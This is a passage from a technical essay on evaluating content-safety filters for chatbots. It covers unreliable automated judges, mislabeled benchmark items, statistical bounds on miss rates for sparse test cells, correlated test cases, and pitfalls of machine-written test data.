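The paper's appendix reports a less reassuring test of the judge, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. With a rating of 4 as the cutoff for equivalence, the judge's precision (the share of accepted pairs that were equivalent) was 64 percent, and it accepted 57 percent of the equivalent pairs. Precision exceeded 90 percent only when the researchers lowered the cutoff to 3 or kept only the judge's most confident answers. With a confidence threshold of 98 percent, precision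 was 92 percent (22 of 24 accepted pairs), but the judge accepted less than 7 percent of the equivalent pairs.

The 64 percent figure probably makes the paraphrases look worse than they were. Only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent, while a model asked to paraphrase a sentence will usually keep its meaning. If 80 percent of the candidate paraphrases were faithful and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 96 percent of those it accepted would be faithful. Even 96 percent may be too low for a set-level flip rate, because a single unfaithful paraphrase can make a reply count as a flip. With ten paraphrases per reply and independent errors, more than a third of the sets would contain at least one unfaithful paraphrase.

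Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which sounds like ordinary security advice. The larger Llama Guard scored the original at 0.21 (unsafe) and the paraphrase at 0.90 (safe), and both verdicts are defensible. After the consistency training, the paraphrase scored 0.44, so the filter classified it as unsafe too. Because the training treated the two sentences as equivalent, it may have taught the filter to wrongly flag the paraphrase.

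A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reject good translations. HaloGuard used a second language model to compare each translated harmful request with the English and reject the translation if it softened the request, hedged its intent or reduced it to a summary. In a trial with Amharic, this verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations, although a manual review and a separate check for refusals found them accurate. HaloGuard concludes that current models can't reliably judge intent in Amharic, Hausa or Yoruba, and the verifier was turned off for those languages.

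Turning off the intent check kept the good translations but left no automatic check on intent. The two remaining filters detect refusals and repetitive nonsense, so a fluent translation that makes a harmful request harmless would pass both. A content-safety filter that correctly allowed the translated text would then be scored as having missed a harmful request.

The developers never applied the verifier to harmless texts in any language, reasoning that a softened safe request is still safe. But a translator can also omit the context that makes a request safe. If a bank employee asks for examples of scam messages "so that staff can learn to spot them" and the translation drops that purpose, the result could read like a scammer's request but still be labeled safe.

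### Judges that disagree about harm

Automated judges often disagree about whether a text is harmful, even when its wording hasn't changed. Ugarte and colleagues compared eight models as judges of 706 chatbot replies, half of which humans had labeled unsafe. The table gives the average of 20 runs for four of the models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe replies caught (of 353) | Safe replies flagged (of 353) |
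|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 317 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 268 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 261 | 4 |
| Llama Guard | 0.66 | 127 | 9 |

Llama Guard, the only one of the four built for this task, missed about 226 of the 353 unsafe replies. The paper reports a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.36, but its counts imply that these figures are swapped, meaning Llama Guard caught 36 percent of the unsafe replies and 93 percent of its flags were correct. Some of its misses may reflect a different policy, because the human labels didn't follow Llama Guard's list of harms.

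GPT-3.5 did best, so the researchers used it to judge the answers in the main experiment. Its false alarms matter more there because only about 13 percent of the answers counted as unsafe, compared with half of the replies in the trial. If its error rates stayed the same, about 190 of the 1,126 answers it judged unsafe in the best run would be false alarms, or roughly one in six.

A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which replies are unsafe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 90 percent of 400 replies, mostly because both found most of them safe. At least one of them called 75 replies unsafe, and they agreed on only 36 of those. Human checks of automated judges have given similar results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed replies that a widely used judge had flagged as harmful and found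 that about half were false alarms. They reviewed only flagged replies, so the results don't show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

### A review of 1,420 failures

If labels are this uncertain, some of a filter's apparent errors must be errors in the benchmark. HaloGuard's developers tried to find out how many. They took 1,420 cases in which the filter disagreed with the label in English safety benchmarks, compared each with their own written policy, and gave one of three verdicts:

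| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The filter was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Unclear under the policy | 41 | 2.9% |

The reviewers found that 77 percent of the apparent misses were benchmark errors, but only 3 percent of the apparent false alarms were. These shares imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. The benchmarks label "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, but the reviewers judged both safe, and few people would want a filter to block either. The reviewers also cleared a prompt asking how to "stalk" photos on Facebook because looking at public photos is legal. That decision is more debatable under a policy on harassment or privacy.

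The developers then changed the labels they considered wrong and recalculated the scores. For the smaller model, the miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent and the false-alarm rate from 4.3 to 3.2 percent. The miss rate fell more than the published shares suggest. In the one cycle with a published figure, the reviewers covered 74 percent of the misses, and reversing 77 percent of those would lower the rate only to about 4.3 percent. The difference may come from averaging over several benchmarks, but the developers don't give the counts needed to check.

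One objection is that the developer judged its own filter against its own policy. The report doesn't identify the reviewers, state whether they knew which verdict was the filter's, or give the rate at which two reviewers agreed. But the reviewers sided against the filter on nearly all the false alarms, and people who simply wanted a better score would have excused more of them.

But a permissive policy would produce the same lopsided result even if every benchmark label were correct under the benchmark's own rules. Under such a policy, many of the filter's misses look like overcautious labels, while its false alarms still look like mistakes. HaloGuard's policy is narrower than some benchmarks' policies in at least one respect. It covers requests for harmful help, so an insult aimed at the chatbot scores near zero, whereas ToxicChat was built partly to detect toxic language. Some of the 731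 "mislabels" may therefore be differences of policy. An operator who adopts HaloGuard's policy can reasonably ignore these, but they are still misses under a stricter policy.

Other researchers have also found many doubtful labels, but the errors were less one-sided. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset that includes one of HaloGuard's seven benchmarks. They agreed with the original label on 72.5 percent of the prompts, changed 15.2 percent from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3 percent from harmful to safe, so missed harm was slightly more common than exaggerated harm. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7 percent, against 7.0 percent for the rest), where the disguise may have fooled the original labelers. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another filter, reviewed some of that filter's errors on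 five benchmarks and judged a notable portion of its false alarms defensible, whereas HaloGuard's reviewers excused almost none.

A second objection applies even to neutral reviewers. HaloGuard's developers reviewed only the disagreements, so corrections could only turn failures into successes. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, where a laboratory retests only the samples on which a new test and an older one disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of study bias. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, shows an alternative. It reports what an investigation of the disagreements found but leaves the original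 performance figures unchanged.

The bias from reviewing only disagreements can be small. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 texts has 100 wrong labels, and a filter gives 100 wrong verdicts, independently of the labels. They disagree on 180 texts, 90 because the label is wrong and 90 because the filter is. On another ten texts both are wrong, so they agree and the review misses them. A flawless review would raise the filter's measured accuracy from 82 to 91 percent, close to the true figure of 90. Biased reviewers would distort the score more. If they excused a third of the 90 filter errors they reviewed, measured accuracy would rise to 94 percent.

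HaloGuard's review is therefore good evidence that benchmark labels contain many errors, but weaker evidence for a miss rate of 3.1 percent. It can't support a comparison with other filters, because the developers corrected the labels only for their own two models. The smaller model's F1 score rose from 90.9 to 95.3 after the review. The best competing filter in their comparison, whose failures nobody reviewed, scored 87.0.

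## How thin cells are found and refilled

After a tester removes the texts with doubtful labels, some cells may have few valid cases left. A thin cell has too few cases to show how well the filter performs there, while a failing cell has enough cases and too many misses. Cell 15 of the bank-scam grid, where the example filter caught 2 of 20, is failing. A cell with three cases and one miss is thin. The tester can fix a thin cell by writing more test cases, but fixing a failing cell requires changing the training data, the threshold or the policy.

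Confusing the two can lead to the wrong fix. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the filter's high false-alarm rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to thin data, and claims that these languages have the smallest shares of harmful texts in the release. Other figures in the same report contradict this. In the table, the number of texts per language is an average calculated from each group's share of the training data, and the false-alarm rates are for the smaller model.

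| Language group | Training texts per language | Harmful share | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16,100 | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 21,300 | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 17,600 | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 17,200 | 30.1% | 62.7% |
| Indic | 16,100 | 28.7% | 68.5% |

The two language groups with the worst results have a larger share of harmful training texts than the other three. An Indic language also has as many training texts, on average, as a European or Semitic one. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the model card for the larger version, includes what seem to be older results, in which the same two groups had few false alarms but many misses. The card attributes those misses to a shortage of harmful examples, which is plausible, but such a shortage is an odd explanation for false alarms. Poor translations, or a base model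 that knows these languages less well, seem at least as likely, and adding more texts of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### Fewer than seven cases per cell

The grid in *HaloGuard 1.0* shows how quickly cells become thin. The policies on harmful subjects have 2,416 subcategories. At 27 cells each, they would make 65,232 cells. The dataset has 440,545 harmful texts across all languages, so each cell would have fewer than seven on average.

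That average is probably too low, because the 2,416 subcategories include safe ones. If 17 in 32 are harmful, as in the pilot violence policy, there are about 34,700 harmful cells, averaging 13 texts each. But only about 208,000 of the harmful training texts are in English, or between three and six per cell. Most of the non-English texts are translations of English requests, and some of the English texts are existing requests in a new encoding or layout.

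Thin cells are less of a problem for training than for testing. A filter that has learned to recognize role-play in requests about fraud may also recognize it in requests about weapons, even if its training data included few examples of the second kind. A tester measuring the miss rate in one cell can't assume this, because the purpose of the test is to check whether it happens.

### What ten cases can show

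Suppose a filter catches all *n* harmful cases in a cell. The usual 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Catching all three test cases in a cell is weak evidence that a filter covers the cell well, because a filter that misses half of the cell's harmful texts would still catch all three one time in eight.

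Small cells also produce false gaps. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 5 percent in all 27 cells of the bank-scam grid, and the tester has ten cases in each. The chance of two or more misses in a given cell is 8.6 percent, so about two cells will reach that number by chance (27 × 0.086 ≈ 2.3). The average measured miss rate in such cells is about 21 percent, about four times the true rate.

A developer might then add training data for those cells and test them again on new cases. The measured miss rate will drop from about 21 percent to about 5 percent even if the training had no effect, because the bad luck that raised the first measurement is unlikely to recur. Anyone who looked only at those cells would credit the new data with a large improvement.

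Real gaps can also go unnoticed. If a filter misses 20 percent of the harmful texts in a cell, a tester who tries ten texts from that cell has a 38 percent chance of seeing at most one miss. Suppose three of the 27 cells are this weak and the other 24 have a miss rate of 5 percent. A tester who flags every cell with at least two misses will flag, on average, about two weak cells and two stronger ones, and won't be able to tell which are which.

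To remedy this, the tester can write 50 new cases for each flagged cell, which should produce about ten misses in a weak cell and two or three in a sound one. Only the new cases should count, since the tester chose the cells because of their results on the old ones.

### The size of a convincing clean result

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many cases a tester needs before a clean result counts as good evidence. The paper is about harmful outputs from chat models, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful requests that a filter misses.

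Let *p* be the miss rate that the tester wants to rule out. A filter with that miss rate still catches all of *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. To keep it at or below a tolerance *φ*, the tester needs:

*n* ≥ ln *φ* / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01 and *φ* = 0.05 this gives 299 cases.

A related calculation asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the miss rate is *p* and that it is only a fraction *r* of *p*. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate. The odds in favor of the higher rate therefore shrink by this factor:

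Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

Kaur sets *r* at 0.5, so the question is whether the miss rate is *p* or half of *p*. The table shows the number of cases needed for four values of *p*.

| What a clean result achieves | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
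| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Ruling out a miss rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a miss rate of 1 percent. But a system with a miss rate of 0.1 percent would still have no misses on it 59 percent of the time.

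How much the odds should shrink depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If approving a bad filter would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and the tester starts with even odds, Kaur's rule requires the last row of the table.

There is also a limit that depends on budget. If a tester can afford at most *N* cases and wants a clean result to shrink the odds by at least a factor *τ*, the lowest rate the test can handle is roughly:

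*p*(min) ≈ −ln *τ* / (*N* × (1 − *r*))

With 100,000 cases and a halving of the odds, this failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. A clean result on a benchmark of that size is weak evidence against rarer failures. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

Most filters are far from this limit. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts before its developers revised the labels, so a few hundred cases are enough for a useful estimate of its overall miss rate. The limit matters to a company that wants to claim that its filter lets through fewer than one weapons request in 100,000.

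For a grid, the number of cases needed per cell is the larger obstacle. At 299 cases per cell, the bank scam alone would need 8,073 texts, and all 65,232 of HaloGuard's possible cells would need 19.5 million. A tester could use that standard only for the few topics where a miss would do the most harm and accept 20 or 59 cases per cell elsewhere.

A clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 cases and a suspected failure rate of 1 percent, the tester expects about five failures, so seeing none is surprising. Kaur calculates that this clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence about the rate as a single failure would. At a suspected rate of 0.1 percent, the failure is the stronger evidence. But a failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the failure is possible, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

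The formulas also have to be applied carefully when people search for failures. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial in Kaur's sense because the prompts depend on each other. For the same reason, the 198,000 queries that testers sent to Anthropic's final system can't be counted as 198,000 trials.

One skilled campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would succeed 90 percent of the time against a weak filter and 10 percent of the time against a strong one. If the team fails, the odds that the filter is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 cases to shift the odds as much between a miss rate of 0.1 percent and one of 0.05 percent. To use this argument, a company has to measure how often the team succeeds against a filter it knows is weak, and estimate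 how often it would succeed against a strong one. Kaur found that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate.

### Twenty requests in 27 versions

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. In a grid they usually aren't, because the easiest way to fill the cells is to write a few requests and reword each one for every cell. If the filter misses one version of a request, it is more likely to miss the others.

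The standard correction is the design effect. If each request has *m* versions and the verdicts on two versions of the same request have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective number of cases = number of texts / design effect

Here the correlation is 0 if the verdict on one version reveals nothing about the verdict on another, and 1 if the two always match. For 20 requests in 27 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.5 = 14. The 540 texts therefore carry about as much information on the overall miss rate as 39 independent ones. The same number of texts can be worth far more:

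| Distinct requests | Versions of each | Design effect | Effective cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 14 | 39 |
| 60 | 9 | 5 | 108 |
| 180 | 3 | 2 | 270 |
| 540 | 1 | 1 | 540 |

Writing more versions of the same 20 requests would barely help, because at this correlation they can never give more information than 40 independent cases.

Reusing requests does help a tester compare cells. If the same 20 requests appear in prose and as a list, a difference in the miss rate can't come from one cell having harder requests. If results for the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison is as precise as one with 40 separate requests in each cell. Reusing requests is therefore better for testing whether format matters, while writing new ones is better for estimating an overall miss rate.

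The flip rate *f*, the share of verdicts that change under rewording, gives a quick estimate of the correlation *ρ* between verdicts on the original and reworded versions. If both versions have the same miss rate *q*, then *ρ* = 1 − *f* / (2*q*(1 − *q*)). With a miss rate of 10 percent, a flip rate of 9 percent implies a correlation of 0.5, and a flip rate of 2 percent implies 0.89. The more consistent a filter is, the less a tester learns about its miss rate from rewording the same requests.

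Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the average correlation between questions that share a rule is 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. Correcting for the correlation widens the margin of error at 75 percent accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

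*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports much weaker correlations in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. It compares pairs of models and groups the questions into 14 subjects. The median correlation is 0.001, but one pair of models has a design effect of 31.5 because the performance gap between them is concentrated in certain subjects. Versions of one harmful request probably resemble the maintenance questions more than questions that only share a subject, but a tester should measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

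The correlation used to calculate the effective number of cases should come from the filter's verdicts, not its scores, because the calculation depends on whether related texts fall on the same side of the cut-off. Noonan (2026) proves this in *The Exceedance Design Effect* for cut-offs that someone chooses from a sample, as a developer does when setting a filter's threshold. In one experiment, 1,000 rows drawn from a collection of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent cases with the cut-off at the median and 621 with it at the 95th percentile. In another, the scores of questions about the same paragraph had almost no correlation, but there was a small correlation (0.064) in which side of the 90th percentile they fell on. A developer who moves a filter's threshold therefore has to recalculate the effective number of cases.

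Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the formula for the upper bound, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. If the filter missed none of the 540 bank-scam texts, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.6 percent, and treating them as 39 cases would give 7.4 percent. A beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary from request to request, gives about 3.8 percent if the correlation is 0.5. The 0.6 percent figure is far too optimistic, and the 7.4 percent figure is too pessimistic. The tester has to estimate the correlation from other data, since it can't be estimated from a run without misses.

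Ordinary error bars have a similar weakness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, such as one question translated into many languages. These work for large test sets, but they give a standard error of zero when there are no misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right reliability at every sample size.

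### Borrowing evidence from other cells

Pooling gives a tester a better estimate for a thin cell without requiring new cases. The tester combines the cell's result with results from the rest of the grid, giving the cell's result more weight when the cell has more cases.

In a simple version, the tester adds 20 imaginary cases to every cell, with the grid's average miss rate. If that average is 5 percent, the 20 cases include one miss, and the estimate is:

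pooled miss rate = (misses + 1) / (cases + 20)

A cell with 2 misses in 10 and a cell with 20 misses in 100 both have a raw miss rate of 20 percent. Pooling lowers the first cell's rate to 10 percent but the second's only to 17.5 percent, because the second cell has more data of its own. Full hierarchical models estimate the pooling weight from how much the cells differ, instead of fixing it at 20 in advance.

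Researchers have found that this works for small groups in other fields. *SureMap* (2024), which estimates a model's performance for many groups of people at once, notes that averaging each group's results separately gives unbiased estimates, but that these can be poor for groups with few samples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, also used a model that pools across tasks, which the researchers chose by cross-validation.

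Pooling can hide a cell that differs from the rest. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), three of nine experimental cells were inconclusive on their own data, and pooling gave them the same result as the other six. The paper defends this as statistically sound, which it is if the nine cells are alike, but in a safety test it is often unclear whether they are.

In cell 15 of the bank scam, an extreme case, the example filter missed 90 percent of the texts, compared with 5 percent in every other cell. A regression that adds separate effects for framing, depth and format would estimate a miss rate of 27 percent for cell 15 and 18 percent for the six cells that share two of its three values, more than three times their measured rate. The failure depends on all three values together, so a regression with no term for that combination attributes part of the failure to the neighboring cells.

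Pooled estimates are good for deciding which cells to fill next, but a cell with only three cases shouldn't pass just because its pooled estimate is low.

### The refilling loop

Refilling a cell takes six steps, which the tester repeats until the cell has enough cases:

1. Count the valid cases. A case counts only if its label is right under the policy and it really has the cell's framing, depth and format. The tester should count distinct requests separately from texts.
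2. Set a target that matches the claim. A clean result on 59 independent cases supports a miss rate below 5 percent, and one on 299 supports a rate below 1 percent.
3. Generate more texts than the cell needs, because some will fail the checks.
4. Check each text for its label, its place in the grid and its quality.
5. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, including texts that differ only in a name or an amount of money.
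6. Count again, and return to step 3 if the cell is still short.

Suppose cell 15 has 14 valid cases and a target of 59. If the generator refuses 15 percent of requests, the checks reject 10 percent of what it writes, and 20 percent of the rest are duplicates, about 61 percent of requests yield a usable new case (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8). The tester should request about 74 texts to get the missing 45.

A tester can also choose a margin of error in advance and add samples until the result is that precise, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes. This puts more samples where the results are uncertain. It is also safer than adding cases until the miss rate looks acceptable, which would favor runs that happened to have few misses early.

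Using more models as checkers helps less than it might seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on a task about the relationship between two sentences. The models made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent judges. A text that all nine models approve may still be in the wrong cell, so a person should read at least a sample from each cell.

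Some cells stay thin however often the tester repeats the loop. The combination may be unnatural, or every genuine example of it may be safe, as with many overviews of bank impersonation. The tester should mark such a cell as inapplicable and leave it out of the coverage figure, as Ostrand and Balcer did with combinations that cannot occur. Trying to fill it will mostly yield mislabeled texts.

HaloGuard's developers set their target counts for each subcategory, not each cell. A subcategory could therefore reach its target with direct requests in prose and leave cell 15 empty. The developers write that they can measure coverage along the axes and regenerate underfilled cells, but they don't report how many cells were short or how many they refilled.

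### What goes wrong when models write the cases

*HaloGuard 1.0* documents faults in machine-written data. For harmful texts, the most common fault is that models refuse to produce them. When the developers asked models to translate harmful requests, the models typically refused 5 to 20 percent of them in each language, and more in languages with little training data. A refusal can also be mistaken for a translation and enter the dataset. The developers first noticed this when a Swahili refusal passed an English keyword check and entered the data with a safe label.

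They now convert each translation into a vector, compare it with the vectors of 16 typical refusals in several languages, and discard any text with a similarity above 0.72. In their tests, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

This keeps refusals out of the data but doesn't replace the missing texts. Models presumably refuse the most severe requests most often, so if the developer keeps generating texts until the cell reaches its target, the cell will contain mostly milder requests. The filter's miss rate on that cell will then be a poor measure of how often it misses severe ones. The developers reduce this problem by using models that are more willing to translate sensitive content for some languages. A tester could also record the severity of each refused request and have people write the missing cases.

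Weak models also sometimes repeat the same words over and over in languages they handle poorly. This affected more than 27 percent of one model's output in Yoruba. The developers discard a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40 percent of its words are distinct or if any pair of adjacent words occurs at least four times. In a pilot, this rule caught all the repetitive outputs they had seen and rejected no good texts in Tamil, Czech or Greek. The share of distinct words naturally falls as a text gets longer, so the rule suits short requests like theirs, but long documents would need a different cutoff.

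A final check looks for more unusual faults, such as models that translated their instructions instead of the request or returned only "None" or "N/A". A simple count of texts per cell would have included all of these outputs as valid cases.

A less obvious bias is that language models tend to write longer texts than they are told to, by about one step on the developers' scale of length bands. Without a correction, the short and fragmentary requests that people constantly type would almost disappear. The developers therefore ask for shorter texts than they want and keep very short ones from being expanded.

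Machine-written requests also have uniform grammar, state their purpose too openly and lack the slang and errors of real messages. A filter trained on them may learn the generator's style, and a test set made the same way will not reveal the problem. Translation makes this worse, because models turn slang into formal prose. The developers therefore have the translating model name the original's tone before translating and then keep to it.

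Their main countermeasure is style anchoring, in which the generator imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing prompt while writing on the required topic. It writes the harmful request and its harmless twin in the same call, so both have the same style and it can't reveal the label. A further step rewrites some texts to sound more human.

Only some of the anchors are real messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 11 sources with about 161,000 prompts, most of them from safety benchmarks and other purpose-built collections. The two sources that are clearly records of real chatbot use, ToxicChat and a selection from WildChat, provide about 10,700 prompts, or 7 percent. The developers choose evenly among sources before picking a prompt, which should raise the share of real messages, but most anchors probably still resemble benchmark prompts.

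This could matter because benchmark prompts differ from what people normally type. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

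The developers also use a language model to check each text against the policy. If a text has drifted from its specification, the model rewrites it instead of deleting it, so the cell doesn't become thin again. The checker can't read encoded text, so the developers skip it for batches with encoded requests. Cells in those batches can therefore be filled without this check.

Rejected and rewritten texts go into an audit log. If texts meant to be safe under one policy repeatedly contain usable instructions for harm, the developers take this as a sign that the policy or the generation prompt is badly written. The log also helps developers find out why a cell is thin. A cell can be empty because 200 texts were rejected or because 200 requests were never sent, and these problems need different repairs.

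The developers use caps to keep easy texts from dominating the pool. Before they introduced them, safe translations had grown to about 66 percent of the pool, and the filter missed more harmful requests on English benchmarks. Each added language is limited to eight texts per subcategory, and each kind of encoding or layout has a similar limit. These limits protect the overall balance but leave cells outside English thin.

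### Copies, variants and new cases

*HaloGuard 1.0* also describes "upsampling thin cells", which normally means repeating existing texts. Copies can help in training by giving a rare kind of request more influence on what the filter learns, but they add no information to a test. If a cell has five cases and the tester adds three copies of each, the count rises to 20, but a result with no errors still supports only an upper bound of 45 percent on the error rate, not the 14 percent that 20 distinct cases would support.

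Running the same case repeatedly adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same item several times. On one benchmark, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most repetitive errors, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

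A variant of a request provides more information than a copy but less than a new case. A bank-scam request in a new encoding tests whether the filter can handle that encoding, but adds little information about how it handles bank scams. Similarly, a translation mainly tests how the filter handles the language.

Newly written cases add information, and there is some evidence that synthetic ones can fill gaps in a test set. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) describes a method that generates synthetic test data for small subgroups. In an experiment on census records, the method estimated performance on combinations of characteristics more accurately than the available test data alone did. Census records are far simpler than language, so the result may not hold for harmful requests.

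New cases from one generator can still be too alike. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated cases that would match *n*₀ independent ones when all of them come from a single group:

cases needed = *n*₀(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *n*₀*ρ*)

Suppose one model writes every case in a cell from the same prompt, which produces a correlation of only 0.1 between cases. The tester then needs nine cases to match five independent ones, and 81 to match nine. No number of these cases can match ten independent ones, so the tester can't reach a target of 299 without adding other generators, different style anchors or human writers.

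HaloGuard's developers get some outside cases from red-teaming, which runs in weekly cycles, with four days of attacks and three of retraining. A similarity filter removes repeated submissions, and rewards depend partly on novelty. This should produce wordings that their generators would not write. But all submissions must be in English or an encoding of English, so red-teaming can't refill thin cells in other languages.

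Outsiders can check only part of this work. The developers say that each record keeps its policy, subcategory, language and type of transformation, among other details. But the published version leaves out the tags that show which texts have an attack-style wrapper, an encoding or an unusual layout, so nobody outside the company can directly count how many texts combine a given wrapper with a given subcategory, or tell whether a cell holds 20 different requests or 20 versions of one request. The developers also don't mention framing, depth or format among the details they list, so it is unclear whether anyone could count the 27 basic cells from the published data.

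## Whether a filter that passes the grid recognises new wordings

A good score on test cases made the same way as the training data shows that the filter learned what its developers taught it. The developers also need to know how it handles texts unlike those it trained on.

Four tests cover different degrees of unfamiliarity. In this table, cell 15 of the bank-scam grid combines role-play, steps, and questions and answers.

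| Test | What the developer leaves out of training | Bank-scam example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The particular request | A fresh request that belongs in cell 15 |
| New combination | One cell, although its framing, depth and format all occur in other cells | Everything in cell 15 |
| New axis value | Every cell with that value | All role-play requests |
| New topic | Every request on the subject | All requests about fraud |

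A filter can pass the new-wording test by recognising texts similar to those it was trained on. For a new combination, it has to combine patterns it learned separately. For a new axis value, it has to recognise a familiar aim in an unfamiliar framing, and for a new topic, it has only examples of other harms. The tests usually get harder in this order, but a filter trained on tax-office scams may detect bank scams more easily than a strange new framing.

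### Detection on familiar and held-out cells

The generalization gap measures how much detection a filter loses when the requests are unfamiliar:

generalization gap = share caught in familiar cells − share caught in held-out cells

Suppose a developer trains a filter without any role-play requests, then writes 20 new harmful texts for each of the 27 bank-scam cells. The filter catches 342 of 360 texts (95 percent) in the 18 cells without role-play and 126 of 180 (70 percent) in the nine role-play cells. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the texts are independent. The texts in the 18 cells without role-play also have to be new, because otherwise the 95 percent would partly reflect how well the filter memorised its training texts.

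Some of those 25 points may come from role-play being harder to classify, even for a filter trained on it. The developer can check by training a second filter on the same amount of data with role-play included. If that filter catches 95 percent in the other cells and 85 percent in the role-play cells, 10 of the 25 points come from difficulty and the other 15 from unfamiliarity.

Like the flip rate, the gap is zero for a filter that catches nothing, and it does not measure false alarms. A tester should therefore publish both detection rates, along with the false-alarm rate on safe texts from the same cells.

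*aiXamine* (2026), a framework for evaluating chat models, uses "generalization gap" differently, to mean the difference between a model's best and worst category scores within one test. This gap averaged 16.8 points for safety alignment. It measures how unevenly a model performs across categories, regardless of what the model saw in training.

### Splitting by concept

Developers usually make a test set by picking texts at random and keeping them out of training. With reworded requests, this leaves other versions of nearly every test text in the training data. If a developer has 100 requests in 27 versions each and holds out a random tenth of the texts, the chance that all 26 other versions of a given test text are also held out is practically zero. A filter that had simply memorized the requests would therefore seem to generalize.

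Testing a filter on the harmless twin of a harmful request it was trained on is also a problem, because the result partly reflects a topic and vocabulary already in the training data. HaloGuard's developers put 97.45 percent of their texts in the training portion, so a random split would have left about 97 percent of paired test texts with their twin in training.

*HaloGuard 1.0* splits the data by concept. A request, its harmless counterpart, every wrapped or encoded version, and all the translations go into the same portion. A fixed calculation assigns each concept to a portion, so anyone with the same data and settings gets the same split. The developers also keep texts from public benchmarks out of the final test portion.

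This stops requests from leaking into the test, but two concepts in different portions can still share a subcategory, a role-play setup or a source of anchors. Because nearly all concepts go into training, most subcategories and framings in the test portion will also appear in the training portion. The split therefore supports a test of new wordings but none of the harder tests. The developers don't report holding out a framing, a wrapper or a topic, and they give no separate score for the 10,451 texts in the test portion.

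They also hold out a share of the texts in each language, from 10 percent for languages with plenty of data to 70 percent for those with the least. They would rather measure generalization in the languages with little data than over-train on it. This leaves the smallest share of texts for training in the languages that have the fewest.

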